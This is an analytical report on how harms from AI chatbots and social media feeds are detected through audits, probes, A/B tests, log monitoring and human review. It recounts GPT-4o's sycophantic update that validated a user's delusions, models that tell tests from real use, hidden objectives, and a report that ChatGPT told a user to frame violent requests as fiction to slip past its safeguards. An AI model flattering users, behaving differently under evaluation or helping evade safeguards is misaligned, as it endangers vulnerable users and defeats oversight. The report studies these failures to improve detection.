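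Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). Auditors also can't tell the parts of a system apart. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if a deployer later switches the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, since its explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answers.

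With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use those gradients to find inputs that cause failures instead of relying on trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model on a handful of examples to see whether a harmful ability that safety training had suppressed comes back.

The paper gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Querying the chatbot may reveal cases of pandering, but finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't pander. The evidence would be much stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. But a capable model will probably register a user's stated politics whether or not it panders, so auditors may seldom be able to get this evidence.

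The little experimental evidence available also supports deeper access. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed, though one team's failure is not conclusive.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, because only that model shows how the system behaves. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. Queries need few resources, work on any design and reveal no trade secrets. They can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which Cen and Alur accept, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. But Cen and Alur go too far in treating the results of query tests as guaranteed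 to match behaviour in practice. A developer can tune a product to a known test, and a model may also distinguish a test from real use, as OpenAI's replay study showed.

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or visit a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an intermediate level of access, in which outsiders see some internal states and may retrain the model. This can reveal behaviours that sampling the model's answers would miss.

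Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to read a company's governance records and interview its staff as well as examine its models. They say most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out any material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The risks they want audited include addiction to AI and AI that facilitates self-harm. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

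The case for access to records is stronger than the case for access to weights when the harm is to people who use a system or are subject to it. With access to the weights, an auditor can use a gradient-based attack to find an input that would produce a dangerous answer, but the attack can't show whether any user ever typed that input. Logs can, though they seldom show what the user did next.

### Open-weight models

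An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this term instead of "open source", which usually implies a licence with few restrictions. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. But once a copy runs on somebody else's machine, the developer has no logs of what people ask it or what it answers, and the user can remove any filter that came with it.

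*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies. Licence terms also give little control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

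Researchers are therefore looking for ways to trace models after release. One is a watermark, a hidden signal in a model's output or weights. Users can switch off a watermark that depends on the software generating the text, and common modifications such as compressing the model or training it further can make watermarks undetectable. Statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently, but mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of 16 models that are widely downloaded or often used for deepfakes, and found no mention of tracing methods as a safety measure, though some developers may use them without saying so. Tracing can at best identify the model behind an output, so it can't show how many people the output harmed.

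*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends using indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed systems. If customers of a hosted model repeatedly try to use it for a certain fraud, people with an open-weight model are probably trying too. This inference works well for deliberate misuse but is less reliable for harm that depends on the setting. For example, a companion app built on an open-weight model may attract lonelier users, and give the model different instructions, than any product the developer runs.

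When a developer can't see how its model is used, others may still be able to. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep complete logs and link them to patients' records, which might be harder with a vendor's hosted service. When someone runs a chatbot on a laptop at home, probably no organisation has any record of it. Developers can learn something about how a model will be used by offering limited access before they publish the weights, although early users may not resemble later ones.

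### How far interpretability has reduced the problem

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal computations represent. One practical product is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. In the simplest version, the model has a list of activations xⱼ for each token j (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these by learned weights w and averages over all n tokens:

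score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ.

Engineers fit the probe's weights, w, to examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe takes very little extra compute to run because the main model already computes the activations it uses.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put such probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Long prompts were particularly difficult. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each token in a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +4 and every other token scores −1. The average would be +1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which would raise an alarm, but about −0.98 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so the probe would miss the harmful passage. One of the new designs averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the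 highest result, which would be +4 for both prompts in this simplified example.

The team also passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. None of this did much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) says that practical problems still keep probes from wide adoption, and that legitimate security work is often very hard to distinguish from an attack. Khatri (2026) observes in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations suit offline research but don't run inside the software that serves live traffic, and has released a program that does.

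Probes leave much of the opacity of scale in place, because a high score means only that a prompt resembles the ones labelled harmful. It doesn't show how the model will arrive at its answer. Interpretability methods now run in a deployed product, but the Gemini probes are meant to detect users who want to attack someone else, which is a different task from detecting harm to the users themselves. A probe might flag a conversation in which the user sounds desperate, but it can't show whether the reply made things worse.

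### Not knowing why and not knowing what happened

The hospital risk score shows that opacity can hide a bias or hide its cause, and that these are separate problems. The researchers needed the scores, the patients' race and their health records to detect the bias, but they didn't need to know how the model turned a patient's history into a number. They had to know that the model predicted spending to find the cause, and from this they also knew what to change.

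Not knowing why a system acts as it does makes its harms harder to diagnose and predict. A company may have measured a harm but not know which part of the system to repair, or whether the next version will cause the same harm. Detecting a harm in the first place depends on knowing what happens to the people the system affects. The scale of modern models mainly obscures why they act as they do, the split between developer and deployer mainly obscures their effects on people, and secrecy can obscure both.

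Knowing the reasons can still help with detection by suggesting where to look. Anyone who knew that the score predicted spending, and how unequal that spending was, could have suspected the bias before seeing any medical records. But they would have needed the records to confirm it or to find out how many patients had missed the extra care.

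## Companies' own experiments

Companies that run feeds and chatbots routinely use A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compare them with the rest. On a large platform, these tests can detect even a slight harm, whether or not anyone understands its cause. But companies mostly run them to decide whether to release something, which shapes what they measure.

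### How a test decides a release

Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to 500,000 randomly chosen users for two weeks and compares them with another 500,000 who keep the old one. Before the test, the team picks a main metric, such as the share of users who come back in the second week, and a few guardrail metrics, such as crashes and cancelled subscriptions. It also agrees on a launch rule, which is to release the new version if the main metric rises by more than chance would explain and no guardrail metric gets worse.

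Say 40.0% of the old group and 40.4% of the new group come back. The difference of 0.4 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of

√[(0.400 × 0.600 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 500,000] ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. All of it is above zero, so if crashes and cancellations have held steady, the company releases the new version. (The numbers are invented.)

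Under this rule, harm counts against release only if someone has made it one of the metrics. It may even count in favour of release, since a user who becomes dependent on the chatbot will come back in the second week and raise the main metric. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes the engagement that drives social media feeds as at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold.

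Two weeks is also too short for many effects to appear. And because the test compares two versions, it can't detect a fault that both share. For example, it would miss the fault in the hospital score if both versions predicted spending.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that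 it was proud of them.

OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

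An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone tells the chatbot about a rash plan to quit a job. The main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

frank reply: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds one third. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) adds a reason to distrust the ratings themselves. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up, and Lambert isn't surprised that thumbs-up ratings correlate with replies geared toward engagement.

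Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, looked generally good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In the A/B test, which covered ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

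The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release found within about two days what the A/B test had missed. However, the behaviour was blatant and provoked a public backlash. Georgetown Law cites experts who expect more skilful sycophancy to be harder to detect.

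OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

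OpenAI said the harm reached users mainly because nobody measured it. The harm was visible in the model's replies, researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI's written rules for its models prohibited it.

Press accounts suggest that the company also failed to act on what it knew. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for tone found HH sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. OpenAI maintains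 that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. Only dated internal records could settle what the testers said, but in both accounts somebody noticed a problem and the company gave more weight to good test results.

Lambert doubts that the company was chasing engagement, and instead blames researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over gut feeling. If so, the episode would be more worrying for other companies, because it could happen without a bad motive.

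The version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder. If the A/B test compared the update with that version, it could at most have shown how much worse the update was.

### The 2020 election experiments

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election tested whether the feeds made people more politically polarised. They measured a possible harm directly, whereas the GPT-4o test measured what users liked. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiments with outside academics. They recruited consenting users, altered their feeds for three months from 24 September 2020, and surveyed them before and after the vote.

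In the 2020 US election studies, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration. Wagner called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

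Three of the experiments changed the feed itself.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first (Facebook and Instagram) | On Facebook, 68.8% more untrustworthy content and 43% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy content down by 30.6% | No significant change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |
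| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed | No measurable change in eight attitudes |

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported the last of these, with 23,377 users, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They registered their analysis plan before they had the data, so they couldn't pick favourable outcomes afterwards. For all eight attitudes, they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). For affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so a lack of participants does not explain the null result.

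Leaving the platforms altogether also had limited effects. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* describes an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in which a randomly chosen subset deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced their political participation, mainly online. Deactivating Facebook may also have reduced net votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

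These experiments do not rule out that the feeds had done political harm. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the effects of that earlier use. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction in exposure to like-minded sources, though an increase might have had a larger effect. The participants were also unusual. In the experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

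### A control group that changed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, compared Facebook's normal ranking with a chronological feed and found that people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that for part of the study the normal ranking included 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary emergency measures meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible around the election. The 2023 paper did not report these changes.

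Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and had applied throughout the study, the usual algorithmic feed would have had 0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78 times the chronological feed's share, so the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began almost six weeks into the study. This estimate is also rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently.

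Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is a fair answer to anyone who applies their findings to another platform, but it doesn't address the complaint that the control condition changed during the experiment, which readers could not have learned from the paper.

The criticism also weakens the null results on attitudes, though less, since an unusually clean control feed might have hidden a benefit of leaving the algorithm. It probably matters least for the experiment on like-minded sources, where the share of posts from those sources stayed stable in the control group.

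Bagchi and colleagues also point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, whereas the academics had registered their plans in advance. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public. A company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its feed just until they finish.

### Experiments without the platform's help

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) notes that experiments on a real platform usually need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Some researchers have found ways to run experiments without it.

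In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 users completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative in some views. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. The opposite switch had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

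Their explanation is that the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and that some people followed those accounts and kept following them after the algorithm was off. This might also explain Meta's null results, since those experiments removed the algorithm from people who had already used it. The evidence is weaker than the total sample suggests, because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen that feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture.

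The result also matters for companies. If they measure a feature's effects by switching it off for some users, they will underestimate any effects that persist after it is switched off.

A browser extension gives outsiders more control. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to reorder posts on X before people saw them (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in Science, 2025). For a week, 1,256 participants saw either their usual feed or one with fewer or more posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

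Engagement did not change significantly, so an A/B test of that size that tracked only engagement would have raised no concern. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of what they saw, compared with 4.5% in their control group. That difference could be due to chance, but if a platform confirmed it in a much larger test, with millions of users, it would normally count the change as an improvement.

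*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. It compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 users. Some promoted constructive posts, for instance, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, only slightly more than the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected. Users shown the alternatives spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X and 0.37 minutes less on Facebook. Across the platforms, they also reported slightly worse experiences, so a team at X that monitored only time spent would have missed this decline.

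These effects are small. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and most of the others, including well-being and support for partisan violence, showed no significant change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, but their experiment can't test that.

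### What random assignment leaves out

A sound A/B test shows that one version caused a difference in a measured outcome among the people tested, while the test ran. OpenAI's test finding that users liked the new GPT-4o may well have been correct.

Companies could measure more than they do. Stray and colleagues used a four-question survey about recent experiences, which a platform could easily add to its own tests. The 2020 election researchers borrowed a stopping rule from clinical trials and would have ended the intervention before the vote if certain measures of personal welfare had changed much more than expected. But someone has to choose what to measure, and OpenAI left out sycophancy even though its staff had discussed it. Companies also decide which results to publish, and court filings have disclosed research that Meta had not published.

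To detect slow effects, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year or more. If early exposure has lasting effects, as it seems to have had on X, it is better to compare new users who get different versions from their first day. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. Long comparisons are hard to control because the company keeps changing both versions and people may use other products in the meantime.

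Harm to people outside the test is harder to measure, even without interference between the two groups. If a chatbot encourages someone to make a reckless decision, the consequences may fall on a partner or child who has never used it, and usage metrics will not capture them. A feed can also change what politicians and journalists post. They would have good reason to adapt to a new ranking if everyone got it, but little reason if it reached only a few thousand volunteers. For an outcome such as trust in elections, the natural comparison is between whole countries. A company could release a change in some countries first, but it would have few countries to compare, and their politics would differ in many ways.

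## What logs, classifiers and human reviewers catch

After an A/B test ends and the company has decided what to release, it learns about harm mainly from records of ordinary use. A chatbot's records are unusually detailed because people type out what they want and often how they feel. But there are far too many for people to read them all, and much of their content is private.

### The monitoring pipeline of a large chatbot

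Monitoring starts with logs, in which the provider stores each message, usually with the account, time and model version. Nobody can later examine what the provider didn't store, and crash data from cars have the same limitation. Some business customers negotiate contracts that prevent the provider from keeping any of their conversations. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an open challenge, since one answer may involve several servers, filters and outside tools.

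OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's automatic detection tools. Hash-matching compares a fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal material, so it catches copies but not new images. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, the classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

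A message that looks harmless by itself may be part of a worrying pattern, so OpenAI gives the model "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. On the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those figures measure how well the model responds, not how many people in danger it fails to recognise.

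Classifiers find only the kinds of problem they were built to find. To look for other kinds, a company can sample conversations or group similar ones. OpenAI also has AI judges review millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. The judges found problems that users had complained about, problems implied by a change in the user's tone, and some that users apparently hadn't noticed. Monitoring based on complaints would miss that last group. However, a judge may share the blind spots of the model it assesses. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, prefer a judge from a different model family and check its ratings against those of human experts.

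When software flags a conversation at OpenAI, trained staff read it with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. For serious violations, the company disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without sharing the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts did not reach parents.

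Even when every step works, a reviewer who bans someone for planning an assault will seldom learn whether the assault took place, so the company has little evidence for correcting its reviewers' judgement.

The company also has to decide what to search for. In early 2025, according to Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. But in March, executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, and researchers published troubling findings about its heaviest users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break, Khaleej Times reports, but some colleagues thought the study was too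 small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

### Finding patterns without reading transcripts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to search for, without showing staff the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

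1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without identifying details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
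5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which staff can browse.

An analyst might learn that several thousand people asked for help with job applications, but not who they were or where they applied.

To validate Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort common topics, but weaker evidence about rare harms. Artificial conversations are also probably tidier than real ones, where someone may ask for a recipe and then mention that they have stopped eating.

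Clio found problems that Anthropic's other checks had missed. It revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a clear violation. It also exposed errors in the company's classifiers, which sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked for a translation and flagged harmless talk about fights in role-playing games.

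Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't establish users' intentions. For instance, a group of requests for convincing phishing emails may come from criminals or from people who train office staff to recognise them. It also can't observe the full social effects of the conversations, since it works only with what people typed and what Claude replied. The model-written summaries can misrepresent a conversation, and an analyst who never sees the original is unlikely to notice.

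### The cost of privacy

Removing small groups protects privacy but can hide rare harms. In a hypothetical example, an analyst runs such a tool on a million conversations, and it hides any group with fewer than 50. A harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times, so the tool would hide it or merge it into a larger group under a vaguer title. The analyst could lower the limit to five, but a description based on five people is much more likely to identify one of them. Ten million conversations would contain about 100 cases, enough to exceed the original limit, but a larger sample would not help with a harm that affects only a handful of people in total.

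Anthropic partly avoids the conflict by letting authorised safety staff, but not most employees, trace a worrying group back to individual accounts. Privacy then depends on the company's access rules as well as on the software.

Other companies have people read the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that some messages contain sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The same article says Europe's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data must inform users. Contract workers at Meta told Business Insider that they saw unredacted personal data more often there than on similar projects for other companies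 (Smith, 2025).

These contractors read chats to improve the models, not to look for people in danger. Still, a person who reads a whole conversation can notice things a short summary would leave out, such as a user who has been writing since midnight and makes less sense each hour. If users knew that strangers might read their messages, some would probably stop confiding in the chatbot. That would protect their privacy, but the company would lose much of the evidence it uses to detect distress.

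### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental health problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports three of them, which correspond to these numbers among 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
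| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI worked with clinicians to describe such conversations, then estimated how often they occurred in real use. It warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

A short calculation shows how much. If p is the true share of users with signs of psychosis, a detector will flag

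flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Suppose a detector flags 0.07% of people. If it catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.02%, or about 170,000 people. If it never raises a false alarm but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. Both scenarios are plausible, and an outsider who doesn't know the detector's error rates can't tell which estimate is closer.

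OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how well it detects delusions associated with AI. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the Observer newspaper, reports that the company has not disclosed how it defines or detects them. Members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being do not know how it arrived at the figure of 560,000, and one called parts of the process "opaque".

The figures can't show how much of this distress ChatGPT causes. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have that illness alone. It would therefore not be surprising for 560,000 users to show signs of psychosis or mania in one week, even if the chatbot had no effect. But the count could include many people the chatbot made ill.

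Heavy chatbot use can also be both a cause and an effect of mental illness. The Observer reported on Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who became convinced that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was alive. He ended up in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors now believe that his long conversations with Grok brought on a psychotic episode, although it took months for anyone to make the connection. While he was ill, his family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. His logs would have shown heavy use and worsening delusions, but not that his illness was also a reason for the heavy use.

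Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's design matters. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, simulated a vulnerable user whose conversation became steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and became safer as the conversation went on. This shows that developers can change how a model responds to delusions, but because the user was simulated, the test didn't measure harm to real people. The investigation also found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm, and a support group has collected 376 more reports. Those cases may well be real, but we can't tell from them how common such harm is.

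A company can use data it already collects to investigate whether a new version of a model causes distress. It could count signs of distress in both groups of an A/B test, such as the one that preceded the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If each group had 500,000 users and 0.07% of them normally showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be about 350 people per group. A version that doubled this number would be easy to detect, but a 10% increase would add only 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test of that size.

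*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly 1 of every 1,300. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so a company that relied on ratings might mistake some of them for successes. The study measured potential harm in the conversations themselves and did not track what happened to users afterwards.

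### More flags than people to read them

Detection is of little use if nobody reviews the results in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group who search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process confirms that trained people assess flagged conversations, but does not give the number of reviewers or a time limit for reviews.

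The prevalence figures suggest that a small team would fall behind. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a conversation in context, they can read 480 in a 40-hour week. Reading one conversation from each of the 1.2 million users who express suicidal intent would occupy 2,500 full-time reviewers for a week, before counting false alarms. A company therefore has to let software respond to most cases, and choose which ones people should see.

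If reviewers start with the cases the software is most certain about, they will mostly see explicit statements. Research by Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues suggests that delusions can develop gradually, as practical questions give way to personal or philosophical ones and the chatbot keeps agreeing. Such a conversation may never contain a sentence alarming enough for reviewers to see it early.

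### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its checks for violent misuse, and had banned it without telling the police.

After the attack, OpenAI said it had considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it because it had not identified credible or imminent planning, which its threshold at the time required. It contacted the police once it learned of the shooting. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which it discovered only afterwards.

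In court filings, the families' lawyers allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings, according to *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026). An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker to 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate scenarios of mass shootings, CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports. Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT told the attacker how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

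Both sides agree that OpenAI noticed the account months before the attack, so detection did not fail. They disagree about how serious the evidence was and what the company should have done with it. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June would have prevented the shooting in February, but without a call the police could not combine OpenAI's information with their own.

A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so most of the additional reports would be about people who were never going to attack anyone, and armed police would visit some of them because of a short story. OpenAI nevertheless appears to have lowered its threshold. By April 2026 it described its criteria as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without naming the target, means and timing of an attack. It gave no figures for referrals or for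 how many proved justified, so outsiders can't tell how much the change has achieved.

### Three faults that evaluations missed

Internal monitoring can be slow to find ordinary technical faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why Claude gave worse answers to some users for several weeks.

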